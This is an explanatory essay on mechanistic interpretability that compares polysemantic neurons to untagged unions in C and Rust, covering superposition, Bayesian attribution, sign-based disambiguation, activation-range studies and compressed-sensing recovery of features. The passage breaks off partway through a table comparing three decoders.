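# Are polysemantic neurons like untagged unions? Recovering which feature produced an activation

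## Unions, tags and neurons that respond to several things

A union in the C programming language is a data type whose members share the same bytes of memory. A program can store a decimal number in those bytes and later overwrite it with a whole number. This uses less memory than two separate variables would, but the bytes alone don't indicate which kind of number was stored last. Programmers who need to know usually keep a small record, called a tag, next to the bytes.

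Each neuron in a layer of a neural network outputs a number, and many neurons output high numbers for several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Someone who sees only the high number cannot tell whether the picture showed a cat or a car, much as someone who sees only a union's bytes cannot tell what the program wrote. How far the similarity goes depends on what information a union leaves out and whether anything in a network makes up for the same loss.

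### The same four bytes, read two ways

This C union has two members, a floating-point number and a 32-bit integer:

```c
union Number {
    float    real;
    uint32_t whole;
};
```

Both members occupy the same four bytes. Suppose those bytes hold 0x3F800000 (the 0x marks a number in base sixteen). In a float, the first bit gives the sign, the next eight give an exponent and the remaining 23 give a fraction. Here the exponent bits hold 127, which the format defines as two to the power zero, and the sign and fraction bits are all zero, so the float is 1.0. Read as an integer, the same 32 bits are 127 × 2²³, or 1,065,353,216. Storing 1.0 in `real` therefore leaves the same bits in memory as storing 1,065,353,216 in `whole`.

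Programming languages differ on what happens when a program stores one member of a union and then reads another. In C, the program normally gets the stored bytes reinterpreted as the type of the member it reads. This is usually called type punning, and according to cppreference's *Union declaration*, the behaviour was undefined until a correction to the 1999 edition of the C standard. *Type Punning Is (Not?!) Real* (2026), a draft proposal to the C committee, reports that even developers of the same compiler still give conflicting answers about whether a program may rely on it.

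Writing to one member of a union can also leave part of the old value in place. In an example on the cppreference page, a program stores 0x12345678 in a 32-bit member and then 0x0011 in a 16-bit member of the same union. Reading the 32-bit member afterwards typically gives 0x12340011 or 0x00115678, depending on the machine, and both contain half of the old number.

C++ has a stricter idea, the active member. The *Unions* section of its standard says that a member is active if it refers to an object whose lifetime has begun and has not ended, and that at most one member can be active at any time. For simple types, assigning to a second member ends the lifetime of the first. Reading an inactive member is normally undefined behaviour, so the standard puts no limits on what the program does next. *Accessing inactive union members through char* (2026) explains the main exception, which is that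 C++ lets a program inspect the raw bytes of any object through its character types. Ranns (2022), in *start_lifetime_as, placement-new, and active union members*, asked whether some newer operations could leave a union with more than one active member, and the committee still listed the question as open in March 2026.

Which member of a union is active depends on what the program did earlier, and the bytes do not record it. A C++ compiler can run some code during compilation, and while doing so it has to track the active member because it must reject reads of the others. *Checking if a union alternative is active* (Revzin and Vandevoorde, 2023) proposes a function that gives the code access to this record, but only during compilation. The finished program has no such record, so its code has to infer the active member from the bytes.

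Unions in Rust, a newer language, "have no notion of an 'active field'", according to the Rust reference page *Unions*. Each access interprets the storage as the type of whichever field the programmer names, and the programmer must make sure that the stored data is valid for that type. For example, reading a byte that holds 3 as a boolean, which can only be 0 or 1, is undefined behaviour. Code can write to a union freely because a write doesn't depend on what was stored before, but a read does, so every read must be inside a block marked `unsafe`.

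### Where a tag can go

The obvious remedy is to store the tag beside the value. An example in the Rust reference puts a union of an integer and a float in a structure with a tag field, which is I for integer or F for float. A function that tests whether the stored number is zero checks the tag first, because the same bits can mean zero in one type and not in the other. The pattern 0x80000000 is −2,147,483,648 as a signed integer, but as a float it is negative zero, which equals zero. The tag in this example is as large as the number, so the structure is twice the size of the union.

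Sometimes a tag takes up no extra space. A boolean fills a byte, which has 256 possible patterns, but uses only two of them. Revzin and Vandevoorde describe an optional boolean, a value that is true, false or missing, which still fits in one byte. The program writes 2 when the value is missing, which leaves 253 patterns unused. Rust compilers do something similar automatically. A Rust reference (the address of some piece of data) is never the null pointer, whose bytes are all zero, so the compiler can use the null pointer to mean "no reference". Rust's documentation guarantees that an optional reference takes up the same amount of memory as an ordinary one.

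In Rust, a niche is a bit pattern that is invalid for a type. *Don't forget to add the niche* (2025) works through a less obvious case, a type that holds either one 16-bit number or a pair of 16-bit numbers whose second is never zero. The compiler always lays out two numbers, and if the second is zero, the value must be the single number. The post also notes that Rust won't store a tag in padding, the unused bytes that compilers insert to keep data aligned, because other code is allowed to overwrite those bytes and could corrupt the tag.

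Both remedies ensure that no two sources can produce the same value. Every value identifies its source only under this condition, in programming or elsewhere. Let V₁ be the set of patterns that the first member can leave in memory, and V₂ the set that the second can leave. A pattern identifies the member that wrote it only if it lies in just one of these sets, so for every pattern to do so, the sets must not overlap. The optional boolean meets this condition because its sets are {0, 1} and {2}. Adding a tag beside the value makes the sets disjoint by making the patterns longer. In the union of a float and a 32-bit integer, the sets overlap as much as possible, because all 2³² patterns are valid integers, including every pattern that floats use.

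Outside knowledge can shrink the sets. Suppose a programmer knows that the integers in that union always lie between 0 and 999,999, and that the floats are either zero or at least 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude. Then almost every pattern has one possible writer, and 0x3F800000 must be the float 1.0. Only the all-zero pattern stays ambiguous, since it is both the integer 0 and the float 0.0. The programmer is using side information, meaning anything that helps to interpret a value but is not part of it.

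Even a tag hidden inside the value needs side information, since a reader has to know that null means "absent". In the forum thread *Rust enum*, a programmer wanted C code to read the tag from a Rust value, and learned that for most types the layout is internal to the Rust compiler and can change between versions. The bytes contain the tag, but a C program cannot use it without the rule for reading it. That rule is still different from a tag, because it is the same for every value of the type, while the tag can vary from one value to the next.

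### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, usually applies a simple function to the results, and outputs a new list. Each position in that list is a neuron. The number at that position for a given input is the neuron's activation, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector.

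Some neurons have a high activation that is easy to interpret. Researchers have found neurons in image networks that respond to curves at a particular angle, or to the heads of dogs. Other neurons fit no single description. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* discusses one that responds to cats and cars. If it were detecting a property they share, such as sleekness, pictures of other sleek things, like snakes and ferrets, should activate it too, but researchers who ran experiments of this kind found that only cats and cars did. The mixtures can be odder in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of program code and proper names. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare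 in large language models.

"Cat" and "date format" are examples of features, properties of the input that the network represents. That definition is loose, and there is no precise one that everyone accepts. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects that are now called features, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network.

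Most of this work does share one assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces in its present form to the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. It holds that each feature has a direction, a fixed vector that the feature adds to the activation vector in proportion to how strongly it is present. If f is the list of feature values for an input, and the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, then the activation vector h is

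h = Wf = f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + … + fₙWₙ

Each row of W belongs to one neuron and lists how much each feature adds to that neuron's activation. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if its row has two or more nonzero entries.

A layer with two neurons and three features illustrates the formula. Suppose "cat" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), "car" has (0.8, −0.6) and "tree" has (−1, 0). At full strength, cat and car each produce an activation vector equal to their direction, so the first neuron's activation is 0.8 for both. As with the float and the integer, that value alone is not enough to tell which of the two produced it.

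A third way to get 0.8 has no counterpart in a union. If a cat and a car are both present at half strength, their contributions add up to (0.8, 0). Features add in this way, whereas writing to a union replaces all or most of what was there. An activation can therefore come from two features at once, and recovering both features and their amounts is harder than identifying a single union member.

### More features than neurons

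The example has three features in two dimensions. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions, along overlapping directions, is called superposition, and it is the most popular explanation of polysemantic neurons. The idea predates current research on language models, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces its modern version to early studies of embeddings, the vectors that represent words or other inputs. Superposition is linked to polysemantic neurons partly because features that outnumber neurons cannot each have their own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out.

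Overlap causes what researchers call interference. One can measure how much "cat" an activation vector contains by multiplying it, entry by entry, with the cat direction and adding up the products. This readout is 1 for a cat at full strength. For a car it should be 0, but it is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, so a car looks like a faint cat. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues reduce this interference by adding a constant, which can be negative, to each readout and then replacing any result below zero with zero. With a constant of −0.3, the three-feature layer gives the following readouts.

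| Present at full strength | Activation vector | "Cat" readout | "Car" readout | "Tree" readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| car | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| tree | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| cat and car | (1.6, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| cat and tree | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readout gives the correct one, at somewhat reduced strength. If a cat and a tree are present together, their contributions mostly cancel and neither appears in the readout.

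How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others, 57% of the inputs with at least one feature have two or more. If each is present in one input in a hundred, the figure falls to about 1%. Features that are rarely active are called sparse, and they hardly ever produce the bad rows of the table. A network can therefore store three sparse features in two dimensions with occasional mistakes, instead of storing only two and losing the third every time.

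Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They generated artificial features, each zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and trained small networks to compress them into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The score gave some features more weight than others. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it began to store the extra ones too, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A network without the final step that sets negative values to zero never stored the extra features, however sparse the features were.

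Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which helps because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions nearly at right angles to each other. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes layers with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that rare features are natural candidates for sharing, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

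These results show that networks can use superposition, but it is less certain how much large models do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can also occur without it. For example, a two-neuron layer could represent only two features, with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and the two activations together determine both feature values exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about rotated directions, adds that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity, and says that no one has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. The difference matters a lot for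 recovering features. In the rotated layer, reading both neurons is enough. Under superposition, two different sets of feature values can produce the same activation vector, and then even the whole layer's activations are not enough to tell which set produced it.

### Activations as memory

The closest published forerunner of the union comparison is Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). It likens studying neural networks to reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled binary alone. The network's weights correspond to the program, a layer's activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable, a place in memory with a meaning. A reverse engineer has no variable names, so they must work out where each variable begins and ends, and what it stands for,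 before they can understand the instructions that use it.

Olah used the analogy to explain why some neurons are easy to understand. Most bytes in a computer hold one thing each, partly because processors have operations that act on whole bytes. Similarly, many neural network layers apply a function to each neuron separately, which often encourages features to line up with single neurons. Polysemantic neurons occur when features don't line up this way, and Olah compared the trouble they cause to that caused by a strange memory layout in a program.

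Olah's essay doesn't mention unions, though a union is a good example of a strange memory layout. The essay also addresses a slightly different problem. Its reverse engineer wants to know what a location in memory means, and once they know, the answer holds every time the program runs. With a union, they can know that four bytes hold either a float or an integer and still not know which they hold now.

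An informal LessWrong post, *the polysemanticity of polysemanticity in language models*, comes closer to the idea of a tag. It describes 25 neurons that can represent either a piece of program code or a passage from a novel, and a 26th feature that distinguishes the two. The post compares this feature to the plus or minus sign that shows whether a distance of four metres is forwards or backwards. If a network really has such a feature, it would act as a tag beside the value.

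An untagged union is much easier to interpret than a polysemantic neuron in one respect, because its declaration in the C program names its two possible members. A network has no such list of features, and it is not obvious what would belong on one. Olah wanted a definition of "feature" that includes a car detector but excludes a detector for cars and cats, which looks like an arbitrary mixture, and found that hard to write down. If "car or cat" did count as a single feature, the neuron that responds to cats and cars would represent only one feature, and no tag would be needed to identify which feature activated it.

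## What one neuron's value can tell you

Suppose a researcher records an activation of 0.6 from a neuron that they know responds to two features, and wants to know which feature produced it. Like a C programmer who has read a union's declaration, they know the possibilities but not which one applies. What they can conclude from the value depends on what else they know, such as how strong each feature can get and how often it occurs.

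### Features add up

Call the features A and B, and suppose the neuron gives them input weights of 1.0 and 0.5. Its activation is then

activation = 1.0 × A + 0.5 × B

An activation of 0.6 fits A at strength 0.6 with no B, B at 1.2 with no A, or infinitely many mixtures of the two, such as A at 0.3 with B at 0.6. Unlike writes to a union, these contributions add up to the same sum in any order, so there is no last-written feature to recover.

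Knowing the limits on each feature's strength helps. If neither feature can exceed 1, B can add at most 0.5, so an activation of 0.6 needs at least a little of A, and anything above 1.0 needs both. If each feature is either fully present or absent, the ambiguity disappears, because the four combinations give 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. This works only because the weights differ, and telling the combinations apart quickly gets harder as features are added. Twenty such features have over a million combinations, and you would have to distinguish them all using a single noisy number.

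Many networks also apply a function called ReLU, which turns every negative sum into zero. Sums of −0.1 and −5 both become zero, so an activation of zero shows only that the sum wasn't positive.

### Weighing two candidates

If features are rare, usually only one of the two is present, and the problem is closer to the union's. Suppose that inputs with A give activations around 2 and inputs with B give activations around 4, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The neuron now reads 2.2. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

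odds of A against B = (how likely A is to give 2.2 ÷ how likely B is to give 2.2) × (how common A is ÷ how common B is)

The reading is 0.4 standard deviations from A's average and 3.6 from B's. For two bell curves of equal width, the first ratio is e^((3.6² − 0.4²)/2) = e^6.4, or about 600. The odds in favour of A are 600 to 1 if A and B are equally common, and 6 to 1 if B is 100 times as common as A. The table gives the odds for some other readings.

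| Reading | A and B equally common | B 100 times more common |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 600 to 1 for A | 6 to 1 for A |
| 2.6 | 25 to 1 for A | 4 to 1 for B |
| 3.0 | even | 100 to 1 for B |
| 3.4 | 25 to 1 for B | 2,500 to 1 for B |

When A and B are equally common, the best dividing line is at 3.0, and about 2% of the inputs with A fall on the wrong side. When B is 100 times more common, the line moves down to about 2.4, and the researcher mistakes about a fifth of the inputs with A for B. They still make fewer mistakes overall, because inputs with A are so rare.

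If A and B both gave activations around 2 with the same spread, the first ratio would be 1 for every reading, leaving only the base rates. The researcher would answer "B" every time and be right 99% of the time, but would never identify A.

The condition for unions applies here as a matter of degree. The less the sources' values overlap, the more you can infer about the source from a value. The two bell curves and the base rates are side information rather than a tag, because they are the same for every reading.

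The calculation also compares only the candidates on the list. Suppose a third feature, C, is as common as A and also gives activations around 2. The odds of A against B are still 600 to 1, but A is now no more likely than C. A researcher who didn't know about C would be confident in A and couldn't tell from the calculation that a candidate was missing.

### When the sign acts as a tag

Two features are easier to tell apart if one raises the value and the other lowers it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension:

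h = f₁ − f₂

If h is 1, only the first feature is active, and if h is −1, only the second is. A decoder can therefore assign positive values to f₁ and negative values to f₂, so the sign serves as a tag and needs no extra space.

The decoder fails when both features are active. They cancel, so h is 0 and the decoder outputs that neither is active. No decoder could distinguish these two cases from h alone, because h is 0 in both.

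How much this costs depends on how often it happens. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. Both are active with probability p², and the decoder is then off by 1 on each, so its average squared error per feature is p². Someone who ignored h and always guessed the average would have an error of p(1 − p), which is the feature's variance. The share of the variance that the decoder explains is therefore

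R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

R² approaches 1 as the features become sparser. It is 0 for features active in half of inputs (p = 0.5), where the decoder is no better than guessing the average. It is 0.89 for features active in one input in ten and 0.99 for one in a hundred.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add a constant, never scores above one half. The two features contribute equally to the variation in h, and a linear function can't remove the half that comes from the wrong one. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which gives p − ½ instead of 0 when only f₂ is active. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because recovering f₁ requires treating positive and negative values of h differently, which a linear function can't do. According to the survey, a poor score from a linear decoder therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

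A high R² also doesn't show which inputs the decoder gets wrong. The decoder misses the first feature whenever the second is also present, which happens in a fraction p of the inputs that contain the first. If feature strengths can vary, more combinations give the same value. For example, the first feature at 0.8 and the second at 0.3 give 0.5, and so does the first alone at 0.5. You can tell from the sign which feature is stronger, but not whether the weaker one is present.

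The comparison with unions fails a second time here. You can tell which member a union holds as long as the members leave different patterns. But if one feature makes a neuron's value positive and another makes it negative, the sign reliably tells you which feature was active only if the two never occur together. When they do, their sum can look like either feature alone, or like neither.

Training may favour pairs of features that can be told apart by the sign of the neuron's value. Elhage and colleagues trained some toy networks on groups of features in which only one could be active at a time. The networks tended to represent these features so that they interfered with each other, and favoured interference with opposite signs. Where there was room, the networks gave perpendicular directions to features that occurred together.

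A neuron with a ReLU can't use this trick, since its activation is never negative. But many current language models use gated neurons, which can go either way. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the formula for a common type, found in the Llama models among others:

activation = Swish(g) × u

Here g and u are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. A large activation therefore requires a large positive g and has the same sign as u.

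Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, worked out which inputs drive such a neuron strongly in each direction. Inputs that align with the sum of the two sets of weights produce strong positive activations, and inputs that align with their difference produce strong negative ones. The sum and difference are nearly at right angles, so strong positive and negative activations are responses to largely unrelated things. The paper treats each neuron as two features, one for each sign, and recommends that other researchers do the same.

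*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes such a neuron. Its value is +2.76 on program code full of minus signs and comparisons, and +2.74 on a sentence explaining that x − y equals x + (−y). It is −4.53 on a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817" and −3.49 on a phrase about something staying effective "for many years". Anyone who knew this could tell negation from the passage of time by the sign alone, at least for values this extreme.

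Some evidence suggests that signs matter more widely. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested 175 concepts on single words and word fragments and found that the signs of individual neurons carry readable information about these concepts. This doesn't show that two features share each neuron, since a sign could also separate one concept from everything else. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) examined whether networks use negative sums at all, studying neurons whose smooth activation function doesn't simply erase them. Clamping only the negative sums in a small group of these neurons damaged the model's grammar far more than clamping them in randomly chosen neurons.

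### Activation ranges in language models

The Bayes example assumed that A and B produce different ranges of values. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for such ranges in real language models. They fine-tuned three older models, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to classify text, and prompted Llama-3.2-3B with a few examples instead. The texts came from five labelled datasets: AG News, which sorts news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology; DBpedia, which has 14 categories; and three that cover emotions and positive or negative opinions.

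For each neuron and each category, they collected the activations on the training texts and calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The category's range is then

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

NeuronLens attributes a category to a range of the neuron's values instead of to the whole neuron. The range extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the category's mean, which covers almost 99% of a bell curve. This rule is cruder than Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, A's range would run from 0.75 to 3.25 and B's from 2.75 to 5.25, so a reading of 3.1 would belong to both, and base rates would play no part. Two ranges of equal width avoid overlapping only if their means are at least five standard deviations apart.

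The paper reports that the activations for each category form a bell curve, often with limited overlap between categories. The bell-curve claim is well supported, since nearly all neurons in Llama passed a test for being close to a normal distribution. But two categories with identical bell curves would also pass, so the test doesn't show whether the categories are separate.

The overlap measurements are more relevant, and they are mixed. The researchers compared every pair of categories within a dataset. This table shows the share of pairs with little overlap and the share with a lot.

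| Model | Dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG News | 52% | 13% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| BERT | DBpedia | 86% | 4% |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia | 67% | 9% |
| Llama | AG News | 18% | 28% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama | DBpedia | 27% | 24% |

The idea works well for BERT. For Llama, heavy overlap is more common than light overlap on two of the three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal overlap" in the paper's abstract. Llama is also the only model in the table not fine-tuned to distinguish these categories. Fine-tuning probably pushes the categories apart, especially in the second-to-last layer, close to the output, where most of the measurements were made.

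Some neurons' values don't help you tell which feature produced them. Haider and colleagues show two neurons from GPT-2 that are among the most active for all four kinds of news. Neuron 480's ranges for the four kinds are partly separate, but neuron 675's coincide completely, so you can only use the base rates to guess which kind of news produced its value.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), a related study by some of the same researchers, defines a separability score for neurons. The score is 0 when a neuron's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 when the distributions never overlap. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, averaged between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets. For comparison, two bell curves with means one standard deviation apart score about 0.4, and someone using a value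 from one of them to guess between two equally common concepts would be right about 69% of the time. A and B in the Bayes example, whose means are four standard deviations apart, would score above 0.9. Individual neurons varied widely around the average, so a researcher with a well-chosen neuron could do much better than 69%.

### Removing one concept from a shared neuron

Haider and colleagues also tested the ranges by intervening on the models. To erase a category, they zeroed the neurons most active for it, but only when a neuron's activation fell inside the category's range. They compared this with zeroing the same neurons every time. If the ranges separate the categories, the first method should do less damage to the other categories.

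In GPT-2, erasing one AG News category this way cut accuracy on that category by 85 percentage points and on the other categories by 6. Switching the neurons off completely cut accuracy by 87 and 16 points. On DBpedia, accuracy on the other categories fell by about 2 points, compared with 15 when the neurons were switched off. Tests on finer distinctions, such as "he" against "she" or a full stop against a question mark, gave similar results.

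In Llama the ranges were much less selective. Erasing one AG News category with the range method still lowered scores on the others by 48 points, while switching the neurons off lowered them by 66. On DBpedia the drops were 66 and 91 points. The range method did less damage to Llama's general abilities. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the range method and to 12.8 when the neurons were switched off. Any method that changes fewer activations would have some of this advantage, whether or not the ranges correspond to concepts.

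Fereidouni and colleagues replaced the fixed range with Bayes' rule, assuming that all concepts are equally common. Their method estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and weakens the activation in proportion. For example, an activation that is 90% likely to come from the target keeps a tenth of its strength. On AG News, this raised Gemma's perplexity by 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the fixed range and 16.9 for switching the neurons off. The method was more selective than the fixed range on three of the five datasets, but less selective on the other two. So the probabilities contain useful information about individual activations, even where the ranges overlap.

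These experiments are easier than the original task, where unlisted features and sums of several features make a single activation ambiguous. Here the categories form a short list, which removes the unlisted features, and each text in a dataset like AG News has exactly one label, which removes the sums. The Llama experiments were also easier because the researchers kept only texts that the model had already classified correctly.

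Both studies also use "neuron" in a somewhat different sense from the one this comparison began with. Their neurons are the coordinates of a model's hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, the hidden state is the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve "neuron" for coordinates that something in the network singles out, such as an activation function applied to each one separately. A residual stream need not have such coordinates. One could rotate them all, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically but whose coordinates have different ranges. One would also expect a bell curve from any sum of many small contributions, whatever those contributions mean.

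### Categories that overlap within a neuron

Evidence from ordinary neurons is less encouraging. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues summarise their own studies of the first two layers of GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that activate it most strongly on average. They compared the vectors that represent these tokens at the model's input to judge how closely related the tokens were, and grouped them into clusters.

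The clusters' activation ranges overlapped, so sorting the tokens by activation did not sort them by meaning. Tokens with nearly the same activation were often unrelated. They became somewhat more alike only near the top of the scale.

This seems to contradict Haider and colleagues, whose work Pichat and colleagues cite, but the two groups measured different things. Haider's group studied whole texts with a handful of labels, mostly near the end of the network, while Pichat's group studied single tokens with no labels at the very beginning. Depth may explain a good part of the disagreement. When Haider's group looked at all 12 layers of GPT-2, they too found that the categories overlapped substantially in the early layers, and separate ranges began to appear only around the fifth or sixth. It is therefore reasonable to expect usable ranges for broad topics late in a network, particularly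 one fine-tuned on those topics, but much less so for an arbitrary neuron and an open-ended list of features.

Pichat and colleagues suggest that the strongest activations are more uniform because the contributions from a neuron's categories add up. A token that belongs to only one category can raise the activation only so far. The highest activations require a token that belongs to several at once, and few tokens do. Similarly, when A and B each had a strength of at most 1, any activation above 1.0 needed both. If this explanation is right, a very high value does narrow down the input, but it identifies a combination of features rather than a single one.

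Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in a much newer model, Gemma 3 4B. They used an automated test of how easily the texts that activate one neuron can be told apart from other texts. They compared neurons with the units of a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the neurons' layer with units that are easier to interpret. When they took only the strongest activations of each sign, neurons did about as well as transcoder units. When they sampled from the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further. A high reading is therefore more informative than a moderate one, and someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest examples can easily conclude that it has a single meaning.

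The moderate readings are not just noise, however. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the inputs behind them form several coherent clusters, and they suspect that each cluster is defined by a small set of neurons that are active together. If so, much of the information missing from one neuron's value is in the values of the neurons around it.

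## When the whole layer settles which features were active

Suppose a researcher reads every neuron in a layer at once and has a dictionary, which is a list of all the layer's feature directions. The same dictionary applies to every activation vector the layer produces. In practice, researchers learn the directions from data and make errors. Assuming a perfect dictionary shows which ambiguities would remain even without those errors.

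### Three features in two neurons

Take a layer with two neurons and three features. Each feature direction has length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Some of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks learned this arrangement, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* uses it as a worked example.

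The first neuron reads −0.5. If only one feature is active, and at full strength, it could be feature 2 or feature 3. The second neuron's reading distinguishes them, since it is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. At other strengths too, the direction of the activation vector identifies the feature and the vector's length gives the feature's strength, as long as only one feature is active and its value is positive.

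When a program writes to a union, the variables around it don't change, so they can't show which member it wrote. A feature, by contrast, usually changes many neurons at once, in fixed proportions that identify it. The second neuron's value therefore works somewhat like a tag, because it comes from the same input as the first value and resolves the ambiguity in it. Unlike a tag field, it also carries part of the feature's strength. Interpreting it requires the dictionary.

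### Where the example breaks down

The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount doesn't change the activation vector. The two neurons therefore determine only the differences between the features.

This causes two kinds of collision. In one, features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the same vector, (0.5, 0.87), as feature 3 at strength −1. Banning negative strengths removes this collision, and the ban is reasonable for many features, since a text can't mention cats to a negative degree. Any one or two active features can then be recovered, because the vector determines the differences between the three strengths and the lowest strength must be zero.

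The ban doesn't help when all three features are active. At equal strengths, even at 100 each, they give (0, 0), the same as an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Similarly, feature 1 at 1.2 with the others at 0.2 is indistinguishable from feature 1 alone at 1.

Moving the directions around wouldn't fix this. For n directions of length 1 in d neurons, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a lower limit on the squared overlaps between different directions, added up over all ordered pairs:

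total squared overlap ≥ n(n − d) / d

For three features in two neurons, the squared overlaps between directions must sum to at least 1.5. The example has six ordered pairs, each with an overlap of −0.5, so its squared overlaps sum to exactly 1.5. Some combinations of features still collide even though the directions are as far apart as they can be.

### When every combination is recoverable

Mathematicians have studied for decades how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a shorter list of measurements. They call this compressed sensing. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing*, for example, gives the basic condition for a unique solution. If every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, meaning no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others, then an activation vector with at most k active features determines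 the values of all the features.

The reason is short. Suppose two lists of feature values, f and f′, each have at most k nonzero entries and give the same activation vector. Then

W(f − f′) = 0

The difference f − f′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the left side is a weighted sum of at most 2k directions. If those directions are independent, the sum can be zero only if every weight is zero, so f and f′ are the same list.

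The condition is also necessary if features can be negative. When some 2k directions have a weighted sum of zero, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different sets of features with the same activation vector. In the example, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0 becomes w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, which is the first collision.

This is the condition for unions adapted to allow for addition, so no two sparse lists may produce the same vector. Any two of the three directions are independent but all three together are not, so the general condition guarantees recovery for only one active feature. Banning negative values extended that guarantee to two.

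With exact activation values, the condition is surprisingly easy to meet. If feature directions are chosen at random in d dimensions, any group of up to d of them is linearly independent. A layer of 4,096 neurons could therefore, in principle, identify up to 2,048 active features out of any number of candidates. This is unlikely to work in a real layer because the condition ignores noise.

### Why noise demands more

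Two directions one degree apart are independent, so exact activations would distinguish them. But at full strength their activation vectors differ by only 0.017, and an error of 0.009 can make one look like the other. Real activations contain errors because computers round them and because the layer may contain contributions that no dictionary entry describes.

A usable condition therefore has to ask how far apart the vectors are. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build this into their definition of a dictionary. For every list v with at most 2k nonzero entries, they require that

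‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In words, two sparse lists that differ by some amount must give activation vectors that differ by at least γ times that amount. If the noise has length at most e, the lists that fit a measured vector can then differ by at most 2e/γ.

In the 120-degree example with one active feature, γ is 0.71, so noise of 0.01 leaves an uncertainty of at most 0.03. For the two directions one degree apart, γ is 0.012, and the same noise leaves an uncertainty of up to 1.6, which is more than the distance between "only the first feature, at full strength" and "only the second feature, at full strength". Random directions meet the stricter condition with high probability once the number of neurons exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the number of features, though the multiple grows with k.

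### Three decoders on the same vectors

That the answer is unique doesn't mean that every decoder will find it. The table shows what three decoders return for the three-feature layer.

| True values | Activation vector | Linear readout | ReLU readout | Sparse optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
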